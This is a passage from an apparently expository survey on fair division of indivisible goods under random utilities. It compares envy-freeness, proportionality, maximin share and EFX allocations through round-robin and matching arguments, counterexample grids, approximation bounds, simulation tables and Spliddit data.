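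Any cutoff between $n^{2/7}$ and $n^{3/7}$ would work in place of $n^{1/3}$. The counting argument needs $s$ to be somewhat above $n^{2/7}$. The agents who choose first must be few enough that their choices don't collide, which allows $s$ up to nearly $n^{3/7}$ at the top of the range of $m$.

### A proof that uses only rankings

The argument for $m < n^{8/7}$ requires only that the agents' rankings be random and independent, so it does not need the condition on the variance. It would still work if an adversary chose each agent's list of $m$ utilities, as long as the values were then assigned to the items at random.

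Manurangsi studies envy-freeness under this kind of randomness, called random renaming. In one example, due to Benadè and colleagues, each agent values one random item at 1 and all the others at 0. If two agents have the same favourite, the one who doesn't get it envies the other. As in the birthday problem, a shared favourite is reasonably likely unless $m$ is much larger than $n^2$. With 1,000 agents and 100,000 items, an envy-free allocation exists with probability below 1 per cent.

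The agent who misses out also gets less than her proportional share of $1/n$. But her maximin share is 0, because only one bundle in any split can contain her favourite, so every allocation in this example is an MMS allocation.

### How large $n$ has to be

The two halves of the proof overlap only for very large $n$. Even if $\alpha$ were 1, $n^{8/7}$ would exceed $n \ln n$ only once there were about two billion agents. For 1,000 agents, $n^{8/7}$ is about 2,700 and $n \ln n$ is about 6,900, so neither half covers 4,000 items. The limit theorem still holds, but it is a poor guide to instances of ordinary size.

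Amanatidis and colleagues raise this objection. Their own analysis, which Kurokawa and colleagues describe as parallel and independent, covers only uniform utilities but gives much better bounds on the probabilities.

### Round-robin for uniform utilities

With at least $2n$ items, the round-robin result for proportionality already covers the maximin share. With fewer items, Amanatidis and colleagues first have randomly chosen agents, one at a time, take their favourite remaining item and leave, until there are twice as many items as agents. This takes $2n - m$ departures, and the remaining $m - n$ agents then use round-robin. With 1,000 agents and 1,500 items, 500 agents leave with one item each and the other 500 share 1,000 items.

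Nothing in the preliminary phase depends on chance.

- **The agent who leaves gets her maximin share.** With fewer than two items per agent, every split has a bundle with at most one item, so her maximin share is at most the value of her favourite.
- **The others' maximin shares do not fall.** Take Bea's best split and remove the item that Ana took. Spread the rest of that item's bundle over the other $n - 1$ bundles. These are all worth at least as much to Bea as before, so with one agent and one item fewer she can still secure her old maximin share.

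The second fact, which Amanatidis and colleagues call monotonicity, means that only round-robin with exactly two items per agent can fail.

The stated failure probability is $O(1/n)$ for $m > 2n$ and $O(\log n/n)$ for $m \le 2n$. The $O(\log n/n)$ rate is correct for the maximin share but too low for proportional shares at $2n$ items.

With $2n$ items, an agent's maximin share is at most the sum of her best and worst items. Any split among $n$ agents either has a bundle with at most one item or consists entirely of pairs, and in the second case the bundle with her worst item is worth at most that sum. In round-robin, the last agent's first pick is on average only about $1/(2n)$ below her best item, so she falls short of her maximin share only if her second item is worth almost as little as her worst. This happens with probability below about $1/n$. For 1,000 agents, that is less than 0.1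 per cent, compared with a 0.6 per cent chance of falling short of her proportional share.

When $m$ is barely above $n$, this bound is useless, because too few agents remain for round-robin. Amanatidis and colleagues do not treat this case separately, but it causes no difficulty because the maximin share is so small. With 1,000 agents and 1,010 items, ten agents remain, and the last of them makes her first pick from 11 items. Her maximin share is at most the value of her 990th-best item. She gets less than that only if all 11 items are among her worst 20, which has probability below $10^{-20}$.

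With $4n$ items, the explicit bound on the failure probability is $130/n$ for more than 450 agents, or 13 per cent for 1,000 agents. With $13n$ items, it is $8/n$ for 59 or more agents, or 0.8 per cent for 1,000. Amanatidis and colleagues attribute the loss in the constants to their rougher treatment of $m \ge 3n$. Both bounds apply to the chance that someone misses her proportional share, so the chance that someone misses her maximin share is even smaller.

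### MMS allocations inside the proportionality gaps

When the number of items is between $kn/\mu$ and $(k+1)n$, proportional shares are above $k$, but every allocation leaves some agent with at most $k$ items. The maximin share is at most $k$ in this range, because every split into $n$ bundles includes a bundle with at most $k$ items.

In Suksompong's example, with utilities uniform on $[0.4, 0.6]$ and between $1.5n$ and $2n$ items, an MMS allocation always exists but a proportional one never does. With 1,000 agents and 1,800 items, any split without an empty bundle has at least 200 single-item bundles, so an agent's maximin share is at most the value of her 200th-best item. She can reach this value by putting each of her top 200 items in its own bundle and pairing the rest, because any pair is worth at least 0.8 and no single item is worth more than 0.6.

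In this allocation, 200 agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item. At most 199 items are gone when any of them chooses, so each gets one of her top 200. The other 800 agents each get two of the remaining 1,600 items. The agents' maximin shares average about 0.58 and their proportional shares average 0.9.

For the density $1/2 + x$ and 1,000 agents, the approximate values are:

| Items | Average proportional share | Typical maximin share | Proportional allocation | MMS allocation |
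|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0.99 | 0.88 | almost certainly exists | almost certainly exists |
| 1,800 | 1.05 | 0.92 | almost certainly does not | almost certainly exists |
| 1,999 | 1.17 | 1.00 | almost certainly does not | almost certainly exists |
| 2,000 | 1.17 | 1.00 | almost certainly exists | almost certainly exists |

With 1,800 items, round-robin gives an MMS allocation. The last agent makes her first pick from 801 items, and the chance that none of them is in her top 200 is below $10^{-50}$.

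With 1,000 agents and 1,999 items, plain round-robin would leave the last agent with a single item, although her maximin share is close to the value of her favourite. To avoid this, one agent takes her favourite item and leaves in a preliminary phase. The other 999 then share the remaining 1,998 items by round-robin, and the chance that any of them gets less than her maximin share is below 0.1 per cent.

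## Why do the three notions behave so differently?

With $n = 1{,}000$ agents, 1,500 items and utilities uniform on $[0,1]$, proportional and MMS allocations almost certainly exist and envy-free ones almost certainly do not. The same holds for other numbers of items between $n$ and $2n$, except very close to either end. In this range the proportional share and the maximin share both have simple formulas.

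### The two shares side by side

An agent's proportional share is close to $c\mu$, which is $c/2$ for uniform utilities.

To find her maximin share, rank the items from her favourite down. Her utilities are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, so her $j$-th best item is worth about $1 - j/m$. Any split into $n$ bundles without an empty one has at least $2n - m$ single items, so her maximin share is at most the value of her $(2n-m)$-th best item, or about

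$$1 - \frac{2n-m}{m} = 2 - \frac{2}{c}.$$

She can reach this value by putting each of her $2n - m$ best items in its own bundle and pairing up the other $2(m-n)$ items. The values of those other items are spread evenly between 0 and $2 - 2/c$, so if she pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, every pair is worth about $2 - 2/c$. With 1,000 agents and 1,500 items, her best 500 items form single-item bundles worth between 0.67 and 1, and the other 1,000 items form 500 pairs worth about 0.67 each.

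The proportional share is higher because it averages in the extra value of the single items, which she cannot break up and spread over the pairs. A fraction $2 - c$ of the bundles are single items, and they exceed the maximin share by $(2/c - 1)/2$ on average. The difference between the shares is therefore

$$(2-c)\cdot\frac{2-c}{2c} = \frac{(c-2)^2}{2c}.$$

For large $n$, the values and the prospects of a fair allocation are:

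| Items per agent | Proportional share | Maximin share | Difference | Envy-free allocation | Proportional allocation | MMS allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | almost never exists | almost always exists | always exists |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.225 | almost never | almost always | almost always |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.083 | almost never | almost always | almost always |
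| 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.018 | almost never | almost always | almost always |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | almost always | almost always | almost always |

Matching can give every agent an item worth nearly 1, which is more than both shares until $c$ gets close to 2. So proportional and MMS allocations both exist throughout the table, although the two shares differ a lot at the top of it.

By the same argument, the maximin share for other continuous distributions is at most about $F^{-1}(2 - 2/c)$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that an item is worth at most $x$. An agent's maximin share reaches this bound if her remaining items form good enough pairs, as they do for the density $1/2 + x$.

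### What an agent compares her bundle with

Suppose we allocate the 1,500 items before drawing the utilities, giving one item each to 500 agents and two each to another 500. An agent with one item values it at no more than 1.

- **Envy-freeness** compares her item with the best of the 999 other bundles. To her, the 500 two-item bundles are random pairs, and the best of them is typically worth about 1.94.
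- **Proportionality** compares it with the average of all 1,000 bundles, which is about 0.75.
- **The maximin share** compares it with the worst bundle of her own best split, which is about 0.67.

With more agents and the same ratio $c$, the value of the best other bundle gets closer to 2, while the average and the maximin share do not change.

Another difference is that an agent's proportional share and maximin share depend only on her own utilities, so she can list which bundles are acceptable before anyone receives anything. Whether she envies someone also depends on how the other agents' items are grouped. For example, moving an item from Ana's bundle to Cleo's can make Bea envious even if Bea's bundle stays the same.

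### Counting proportional allocations

The counting argument that ruled out envy-free allocations at 1,500 items gives a very different answer for proportionality. Take the same fixed allocation and treat every share as exactly 0.75. An agent with one item gets her share with probability 0.25. An agent with two items falls short only if they add up to less than 0.75, which has probability $0.75^2/2 \approx 0.281$, so she gets her share with probability 0.719. The agents' utilities are independent, so the allocation is proportional with probability

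$$0.25^{500} \times 0.719^{500} \approx e^{-858}.$$

There are $\binom{1000}{500}$ ways to choose the agents who get one item and $1500!/2^{500}$ ways to distribute the items, which gives about $e^{9{,}817}$ allocations of this type. The expected number of proportional ones is therefore about $e^{8{,}959}$.

For the maximin share, the two probabilities are 1/3 and 7/9. A fixed allocation is an MMS allocation with probability about $e^{-675}$, and the expected number of MMS allocations is about $e^{9{,}142}$. The expected number of envy-free allocations is below $e^{-162{,}000}$.

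Dividing the exponents by the number of agents shows where the difference comes from. The number of allocations amounts to a factor of about $e^{9.8}$ per agent. Proportionality reduces it by a factor of $e^{0.86}$ per agent, and the maximin share by $e^{0.67}$. Envy-freeness reduces it by at least $e^{173}$ per agent, because each of the 500 agents with one item must value each of 500 different pairs at no more than 1.

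As $n$ grows with $c$ fixed, the number of allocations per agent grows like $n^c$. The factors for proportionality and the maximin share stay constant, but the factor for envy-freeness grows exponentially in $n$, which is faster than $n^c$.

### Why a large expected number proves nothing

The first-moment method can only show that fair allocations are unlikely to exist. A large expected number of them does not show that one is likely to exist, because a few rare draws of the utilities with enormous numbers of fair allocations can account for the whole average.

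Inside the proportionality gaps, the expected number of proportional allocations can be very large even though almost certainly none exists. One example has the density $1/2 + x$, 1,000 agents and 1,800 items. About $e^{11{,}600}$ allocations give one item to 200 agents and two items to the other 800, and a normal approximation puts the chance that a given one is proportional at roughly $e^{-3{,}800}$. The expected number of proportional allocations is therefore roughly $e^{7{,}800}$.

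Proportional allocations occur only in the rare draws, with probability around $e^{-1{,}800}$, in which at least 200 agents have a proportional share of at most 1. Those draws have so many proportional allocations that the average number over all draws is still extremely large.

One way to use the expected number of fair allocations to prove that one exists is to show that the actual number is rarely far from its average. This requires accounting for every pair of allocations, since two allocations that give many items to the same agents tend to be fair or unfair together.

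Matching arguments avoid this problem by counting obstacles to a matching, namely the groups of agents that fail Hall's condition, instead of allocations. If the expected number of such groups tends to zero, then with probability tending to one there are none and a matching exists. The first-moment method can therefore prove existence here.

For the 1,000 agents and 1,500 items with uniform utilities, a cutoff of 0.85 is well above every agent's proportional share. Suppose each agent must get one of the first 1,000 items and accepts only items it values at 0.85 or more. The most likely obstacles are an agent who accepts none of these items and an item that no agent accepts. The expected number of such obstacles is $2{,}000 \times 0.85^{1000}$, or about $e^{-155}$, so a matching almost certainly exists.

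Matching works directly here because each agent's cutoff does not depend on what the others get. For envy-freeness, Manurangsi and Suksompong also had to shorten the lists.

### Why divisibility matters for some notions and not others

**Envy-freeness.** If $n$ divides $m$, we can give every agent $r = m/n$ items. For an allocation fixed in advance, all $n$ bundles then look alike to an agent before she draws her utilities, so the chance that her own is the best is exactly $1/n$. This is far more than $2^{-(n-1)}$, the chance if her $n - 1$ comparisons were independent coin tosses. The comparisons are strongly related, because a good bundle of her own helps with all of them. The expected number of envy-free allocations in which everyone gets $r$ items is therefore

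$$\frac{(rn)!}{(r!)^n}\cdot\frac{1}{n^n}.$$

With 1,000 agents, this is about $e^{-996}$ for $r = 1$ and $e^{5{,}606}$ for $r = 2$. The positive exponent is consistent with the matching proof for $m = 2n$, but it does not prove existence.

If the items don't divide evenly among the agents, those with fewer items lose this advantage. With 1,500 items, even an agent whose single item is worth the maximum of 1 avoids envy with probability only $2^{-500}$, because one good item cannot make up for the lack of a second. This disadvantage shrinks as bundles grow, so the remainder stops mattering once the number of items is a large enough multiple of $n \log n/\log\log n$.

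**Proportionality.** An agent's share is close to $c\mu$, which rises smoothly with the number of items, whether or not $n$ divides $m$. The remainder matters only in the gaps, where $c\mu$ is more than $\lfloor c \rfloor$ items can be worth. With at least $n$ items, $\lfloor c \rfloor$ is more than $c/2$, so there are gaps only if $\mu$ is above 1/2.

**The maximin share.** When $n$ does not divide $m$, some agents must get fewer items than others. But every split an agent can make also has some smaller bundles, which lowers the agent's maximin share. The theorem of Kurokawa and colleagues therefore needs no condition on the remainder.

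### Envy-freeness up to any item

Proportionality and the maximin share both replace the comparison with other agents' bundles by a number. Envy-freeness up to any item (EFX) keeps the comparison but allows for a difference of one item. An allocation is EFX if

$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$$

for all agents $i$ and $j$ and every item $g$ in $A_j$. Agent $i$ may envy agent $j$, but removing any single item from $j$'s bundle must end the envy. The hardest case is removing the item that agent $i$ values least.

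Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) dates the proposal of EFX to 2016 and quotes Ioannis Caragiannis, one of the researchers who introduced it, as saying that EFX is "closest to fairness" of the properties we have.

The allocation among Ana, Bea and Cleo at the start is EFX but neither envy-free nor proportional. Ana envies Cleo, but Cleo's bundle is a single item, so removing it leaves nothing. Bea values her own bundle at 10 and Ana's at 12, but removing either item from Ana's bundle leaves it worth at most 7 to Bea.

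EFX does not fit into the chain that the other three notions form below envy-freeness. A proportional allocation need not be EFX. For example, three agents might share the items, with Ana valuing her own bundle at a third of the total and Bea's three equally good items at the other two thirds. Removing one item from Bea's bundle leaves it worth four ninths of the total to Ana, which is still more than her own.

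An EFX allocation need not be an MMS allocation either. Suppose two agents both value five items at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. If the first agent gets items worth 3 and 2 and the second gets items worth 3, 2 and 2, the allocation is EFX, because removing any item from the second bundle leaves at most 5. But the first agent's bundle is worth only 5, and her maximin share is 6, because the items can be split into two worth 3 each and three worth 2 each.

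Envy-free allocations do not always exist. When utilities are additive, EFX allocations always exist for three agents, but whether they always exist for four or more is an open question. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an instance with three agents and eight items that has no EFX allocation, but its utilities are submodular (an item adds less value to a larger bundle) rather than additive.

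Prakash HV (2026), in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time*, proves that an approximately EFX allocation always exists for any number of agents with additive utilities. In this allocation, every agent values her own bundle at least 0.647 times as much as any other bundle with any one item removed.

Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that when utilities are drawn at random from any PDF-bounded distribution, an exact EFX allocation exists with high probability, whatever the relation between $m$ and $n$. The theorem has no condition on the mean, so it also covers the gaps in which proportional allocations almost never exist.

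With 1,500 items, envy-freeness requires an agent with one item to value every two-item bundle at no more than 1. EFX removes an item from the other bundle before the comparison, so she only has to value her item at least as much as each of the 1,000 items in the two-item bundles. For an allocation fixed in advance, this has probability $1/1001$, compared with at most $2^{-500}$ for envy-freeness. An agent with two items is satisfied under EFX whenever they are worth at least 1 together, which has probability 1/2. The expected number of EFX allocations is therefore at least about $e^{6{,}016}$.

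To prove existence, Manurangsi and Suksompong write $m = rn + q$, where $q$ is the remainder, and use different algorithms for different cases. With at most $n$ items, giving each agent at most one is enough. An envy-free allocation, which is also EFX, almost surely exists if $q = 0$ and $r \ge 2$, or if $r$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\log n/\log\log n$, which leaves three cases.

If the remainder $q$ grows with $n$, the allocation method is round-robin with the order reversed in the last, incomplete round. The $q$ agents who picked last in the earlier rounds get the extra items, and the very last agent chooses first.

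Suppose Ana gets $r$ items and Bea gets $r + 1$. Ana then picked before Bea in each of the first $r$ rounds, so she values her $t$-th pick at least as much as Bea's $t$-th pick, and at least as much as Bea's $(t+1)$-th. Whichever item we remove from Bea's bundle, we can match each of the remaining $r$ items to a different item of Ana's that she values at least as much. So Ana does not envy Bea after the removal, whatever the utilities are.

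For the other comparisons, it is enough that every agent with $r + 1$ items values them at at least $r$ and every agent with $r$ items values them at at least $r - 1$. This holds with high probability, and the bound on the failure probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt q$.

With 1,000 agents and 1,500 items, only the last agent to pick is at any real risk. She makes her first pick from 1,000 items and later takes the one item left over. Her two items together are worth less than 1 only if the second is worth less than about 0.001, which has a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

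Ordinary round-robin would almost certainly fail. The first 500 agents would get two items each, and each of the last 500 would have a 1 in 3 chance that one of the first 500 took her favourite item in the first round. She would then envy that agent even after the other item in the bundle was removed, because her favourite would remain. The chance that this happens to none of the last 500 agents is $(2/3)^{500}$, or about $e^{-203}$.

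If there are at least two items per agent ($r \ge 2$) and the remainder $q$ stays bounded, the algorithm divides the first $rn$ items by the matching method that produces an envy-free allocation, then gives the $q$ leftover items to any $q$ agents, one each.

Bea can object to Ana's extra item only if she values both that item and one of Ana's earlier items at almost 1. Each is unlikely, and the chance that this affects a given agent is of order $1/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it almost surely affects none of the $n$ agents.

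The reversed round-robin is unreliable when the number of items $m$ exceeds the number of agents $n$ by only a small constant. With 1,000 agents and 1,002 items, for example, the last agent chooses both of her items from the last three. She may value the two together at less than a single item in another agent's bundle.

Manurangsi and Suksompong instead begin with the threshold matching that has the highest total utility among those giving every agent one item worth nearly 1. No group of agents can then envy each other in a circle, because passing the items around the circle would raise the total. We can therefore order the agents so that each comes before anyone she envies.

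The first $q$ agents in this order each get one leftover item. An agent further down does not envy any of them for their original items, since she would otherwise come before them. She does not prefer a leftover item to her own either, since switching to it would then raise the total utility. Each item in a two-item bundle is thus worth no more to her than her own. The $q$ agents with two items almost surely value their own bundles at 1 or more, and removing an item from anyone else's bundle leaves at most one item, which is worth at most 1.

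## How do these results fit the known counterexamples and experiments?

With random utilities, the chance that an MMS allocation exists tends to 1. Bouveret and Lemaître generated thousands of instances without finding one that lacked an MMS allocation, and they suspected that one always exists. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang disproved this in 2014 with an instance of three agents and 12 items. For $n$ agents their construction needs $n^n$ items, which is 256 for four agents. Kurokawa and colleagues then found instances for every $n \ge 3$ with at most $3n + 4$ items.

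### Rows against columns

The idea is easiest to see when valuations are not additive. *On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige, 2026) describes a well-known example with two agents and four items in a two-by-two grid. One agent values a bundle at 2 if it contains a whole row and at 1 otherwise, and the other does the same with columns. Each agent can split the items into two bundles they value at 2, so both maximin shares are 2. But every row shares an item with every column, so the agents cannot both get a bundle they value at 2.

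Additive utilities make this harder to arrange, because the values of single items have to make whole rows and columns worth more than other combinations. Kurokawa and colleagues manage it for four agents with 14 items in a four-by-four grid. Scaled up to whole numbers, the starting values are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 57,344 | 1 | – | 8,191 |
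| Row 2 | 16 | 49,152 | 240 | 16,128 |
| Row 3 | – | 4,095 | 32,768 | 28,673 |
| Row 4 | 8,176 | 12,288 | 32,528 | 12,544 |

Every row and every column adds up to 65,536. No other division into four bundles gives exactly 65,536 each, so any other division has a bundle worth 65,535 or less.

Ana and Bea now value the top three items in column 4 at 0.01 less and the bottom one at 0.03 more. To them the columns are still worth 65,536 each, but the first three rows are each worth 0.01 less. Cleo and Dan make the same adjustment along row 4, so to them the rows are still equal and the first three columns are each worth 0.01 less. Everyone's maximin share is 65,536.

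If the four agents divide the items by rows, only row 4 is good enough for Ana or Bea, so one of them gets too little. If they divide by columns, Cleo and Dan have the same problem with column 4. Any other division has a bundle worth at most 65,535 before the adjustments, which add at most 0.03, so whoever gets that bundle receives less than their maximin share.

The adjustment has to be small compared with the gaps between possible bundle values. Kurokawa and colleagues write that 1/64 of the maximin share, or 1,024 points on this scale, is small enough, but an MMS allocation exists with that adjustment. In that allocation, Ana takes column 3, Bea takes the items with starting values 16, 49,152, 4,095 and 12,288, which are worth 65,551 to her, Cleo takes row 1, and Dan takes the other four items, which he values at 67,569. Any adjustment below a third of a point is small enough.

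### Why a little noise destroys the counterexample

Kurokawa and colleagues note that tiny random perturbations are extremely likely to invalidate these instances. In the four-agent case, each agent's utility for each item could change by an independent random amount of about 0.1 points. These changes are much larger than the adjustments of 0.01, but too small to make any split other than the rows and the columns competitive.

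Each agent's maximin share is now the value of the worst bundle in whichever of the two splits is better for her. She accepts every bundle in that split. She also accepts at least one bundle in the other split, because its best bundle is worth at least her average value per bundle and her maximin share is at most that average.

Dividing by rows can therefore fail only if at least two agents who do better by columns compete for too few rows, and the same holds with rows and columns swapped. With four agents, both divisions fail only if two agents accept only the same single row and the other two accept only the same single column. The adjustments for Ana, Bea, Cleo and Dan create this pattern. By a rough estimate, random noise produces it in fewer than one in 10,000 draws.

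### How large a share is always possible?

Since the full maximin share is not always possible, researchers have looked for the largest fraction of it that every agent can always get. Half is easy to guarantee. Scale each agent's utilities so that her maximin share is 1. If someone values a single item at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves, which does not lower anyone else's maximin share. Once no such item remains, put items into a bag one by one until someone values the bag at 1/2 or more, give it to her, and repeat with a new bag. Each remaining agent valued the bag at less than 1/2 before the last item went in, and valued that item at less than 1/2, so the whole bag is worth less than 1 to her. If $k$ agents remain when the bag-filling starts, each values the remaining items at $k$ or more in total, so the items do not run out before everyone has a bag.

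Better fractions need more careful versions of these two steps. Procaccia and Wang reached 2/3 in 2014, and other researchers reached 3/4 in 2018 and 3/4 + 3/3836 in 2024. *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to 10/13, or about 0.769. The best guarantee that holds for every number of agents is now 7/9, or about 0.778, from *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025), which also gives a fast algorithm and a computer-checked proof.

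The strongest impossibility result comes from Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*. Their instance has 11 items and four agents, two of each type:

| Item | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

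Type 1 can split the items into {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i} and {j, k}, each worth 21. Type 2 can split them into {d, g, j}, {a, e, k}, {b, h} and {c, f, i}, also worth 21 each. A computer check of all $4^{11}$ allocations, about 4.2 million, shows that someone always gets 20 or less. The two types rank the items the same way, apart from ties, whereas in the symmetric model their rankings are independent.

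| Number of agents | Fraction of the maximin share that is always possible | No larger fraction is always possible than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 39/40 = 0.975 |
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| Any number | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |

In November 2026, two teams independently proved that the largest fraction of the maximin share that every agent can be guaranteed tends to 1 as the number of agents grows, even for worst-case utilities and any number of items. The proofs are in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026).

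Lin and colleagues prove only slow convergence, with a bound on the shortfall of order $(\log\log n/\log n)^{1/8}$. Even if the constant in front were 1, the bound would be about 0.8 for a million agents, which is weaker than the known guarantee of 7/9 of the maximin share. Ezra and Garbuz show that the shortfall never vanishes completely. For every large $n$, they construct instances in which someone misses at least a constant times $1/(\log n)^2$ of her maximin share. The constant is tiny, and for 65,536 agents their proof gives a shortfall of about one part in 80 million.

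According to Feige, an MMS allocation always exists with three agents and up to eight items, or four agents and up to ten, and neither limit can be raised. For a large number of agents $n$, the limit is $n$ plus a multiple of $\log n$.

### What the simulations measured

Bouveret and Lemaître tested three, four and five agents with between $n$ and 11 items, 24 combinations in all. For each combination they drew 1,000 instances with uniform utilities on $[0,1]$. They made a second version of each instance by rearranging every agent's utilities so that all agents ranked the items in the same order.

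The second, same-order version is a harder test for the maximin share, because if it has an MMS allocation, so does the original instance. To construct one, we go through the items of the same-order version from best to worst, and whoever receives each item there picks her favorite remaining item in the original. Whoever picks $p$-th finds only $p-1$ items gone, so she gets something at least as good as her $p$-th best item. Everyone therefore does at least as well as in the same-order version, and the maximin shares are the same in both.

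All 48,000 instances had an MMS allocation, but 19 of the 24 combinations have so few items that one always exists. Only the other five combinations, with 5,000 uniform instances and their same-order versions, provide evidence about how often an MMS allocation exists. Finding no failure in the 5,000 uniform instances suggests that, averaged over the five combinations, fewer than about 0.06 per cent of such instances lack an MMS allocation.

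The results for the other two notions are more varied. For five agents, the number of instances out of 1,000 with a fair allocation was:

| Items | Proportional, independent rankings | Envy-free, independent rankings | Proportional, same ranking | Envy-free, same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 839 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 991 | 38 | 62 | 0 |
| 7 | 989 | 73 | 430 | 0 |
| 8 | 970 | 178 | 764 | 0 |
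| 9 | 964 | 561 | 896 | 29 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 985 | 941 | 142 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 987 | 302 |

With five items, the formula $n!/n^n$ predicts 38 envy-free instances in 1,000, close to the 43 found in the simulation. Proportional allocations become slightly rarer between six and nine items, because agents' proportional shares rise with each added item but there are still too few items for everyone to get two.

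The trends in $n$ also agree with the limit theorems. With as many items as agents, a proportional allocation existed in 62 per cent of instances for three agents, 75 per cent for four and 84 per cent for five. With one more item than agents, the share of instances with an envy-free allocation fell from 32 per cent for three agents to 13 for four and 4 for five.

For large $n$, envy-free allocations are almost certain to exist with $2n$ items and almost impossible with $2.5n$. This drop does not appear with four agents, where they existed in 978 of 1,000 instances with eight items ($2n$) and in all 1,000 with ten ($2.5n$).

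Dickerson and colleagues report that in their simulations of envy-freeness, the theory's predictions hold even for quite small numbers. They also measured how hard it is for a computer to decide whether an envy-free allocation exists, and found that the problem is hardest on average at the transition, where instances with and without such an allocation are both common.

### What Spliddit promised

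Each Spliddit user divided 1,000 points among the items. The site guaranteed users two thirds of their maximin share, based on Procaccia and Wang's theorem. The experiments, and later the limit theorem of Kurokawa and colleagues, supported its statement that users were "extremely likely" to get the full share.

In *Putting Fair Division on the Map*, Böhm, Bredereck and colleagues analyzed all 5,574 instances submitted to Spliddit by June 2025. More than half of them (3,152) had three agents and six items, a size at which an MMS allocation always exists.

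An allocation can give everyone their maximin share and still look unfair. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) quotes an email from a user who had tried Spliddit with three people and five items, with each person placing 200 points on every item. No envy-free or proportional allocation exists in that case, so Spliddit fell back on the maximin share of 200 points each. It gave one person three items and the others one each.

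In May 2016 Spliddit switched to the maximum Nash welfare allocation, which maximizes the product of the users' utilities. In the user's example, this product is 32 million for a 2–2–1 division and only 24 million for a 3–1–1 division. The new rule always gives an allocation that is envy-free up to one good, meaning that any envy towards another person would end if some single item were removed from that person's bundle.

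In the worst case, the new rule guarantees a smaller fraction of the maximin share, $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$, which is 1/2 for three agents and about 0.28 for ten. But on 1,281 real instances from the site, it gave everyone the full maximin share more than 95 per cent of the time and always at least three quarters of it.

Envy-free allocations are common in the real data too. *Fair Allocations for Smoothed Utilities* (Bai, Feige and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71 per cent of more than 4,300 Spliddit instances had one. Among the 401 instances with at least three items per agent, 93 per cent did.

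### Smoothed utilities

The symmetric model explains these figures poorly, because real users' tastes have patterns that independent draws almost never produce. Bai and colleagues give the example of friends who share season tickets. Some work at the same company and have no use for games on certain weekdays, and two others agree on the best games but care about them to different degrees.

Böhm and colleagues test this by placing instances on a two-dimensional map, where instances with similar utilities lie close together. Instances with independent uniform or exponential utilities form a tight cluster near the point where everyone values all items equally. Real instances are much more spread out, and Böhm and colleagues doubt how far results for independent utilities carry over to them.

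Bai and colleagues replace the symmetric model with smoothed analysis, which studies what happens to an arbitrary instance after small random changes. An adversary first picks any base utilities between 0 and 1. Then each agent's utility for each item independently increases, with probability $p$, by a random amount drawn from a fixed continuous distribution. This is the worst case when $p = 0$ and the symmetric model when $p = 1$ and all the base utilities are zero.

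An envy-free allocation exists with high probability when $n$ grows, $m$ is much larger than $n \ln n$, and $pm$, the average number of boosts per agent, is sufficiently larger than $\ln n$. One also exists with high probability when $n$ stays bounded and $pm$ tends to infinity. Bai and colleagues show that the number of boosts they require is the smallest possible up to a constant factor.

The proof divides the items into two groups.

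1. Each item that has a boost for somebody goes to the agent with the largest boost for it. Every agent is equally likely to win such an item, whatever the base utilities are.
2. The remaining items are divided so that the allocation is envy-free up to one good. An agent's envy from this group is at most 1, the highest possible base utility.

When boosts are rare, an agent gets most of her own boosts, so she gains an amount of order $pm$. The boosts alone decide who gets each item, so the base utilities in the first group can favour another agent's bundle only by chance. This chance difference is of order $\sqrt{pm}$ for one pair of agents and at most of order $\sqrt{pm \ln n}$ over all pairs. The gain from boosts is larger once $pm$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln n$.

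With ten agents, 10,000 items, boosts uniform on $[0,1]$ and $p = 0.02$, each agent has about 200 boosts. On average, she values her own bundle about 93 more than any other agent's, with a standard deviation of at most about 25. By a normal approximation, someone is envious in at most about 1 per cent of draws, whatever base utilities the adversary chose.

This argument assumes that we can tell boosts from base utilities, which we can't in practice, so Bai and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only the total utilities and works under the same conditions. The simple methods from the symmetric model can both fail here. Giving each item to whoever values it most can leave an agent who has low base utilities with nothing. Round-robin can produce envy even when each agent has about $m^{0.33}$ boosts, which is far more than $\ln n$ when $n$ is small.

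Every envy-free allocation is also proportional and gives each agent at least their maximin share (MMS), so proportional and MMS allocations exist under the same conditions. Bai and colleagues add an algorithm whose allocation is proportional with high probability and always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody. For the maximin share, the existence result explains why counterexamples are fragile when there are many items, but it does not cover an instance with 14 items, which needs the argument about rows and columns.

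### Three people or ten

For three people, only the limit theorems that let the number of items grow apply. They promise that all three kinds of fair allocation almost surely exist if there are enough items. How many are enough is a matter for simulation. In Bouveret and Lemaître's uniform instances with three agents, the answer was seven:

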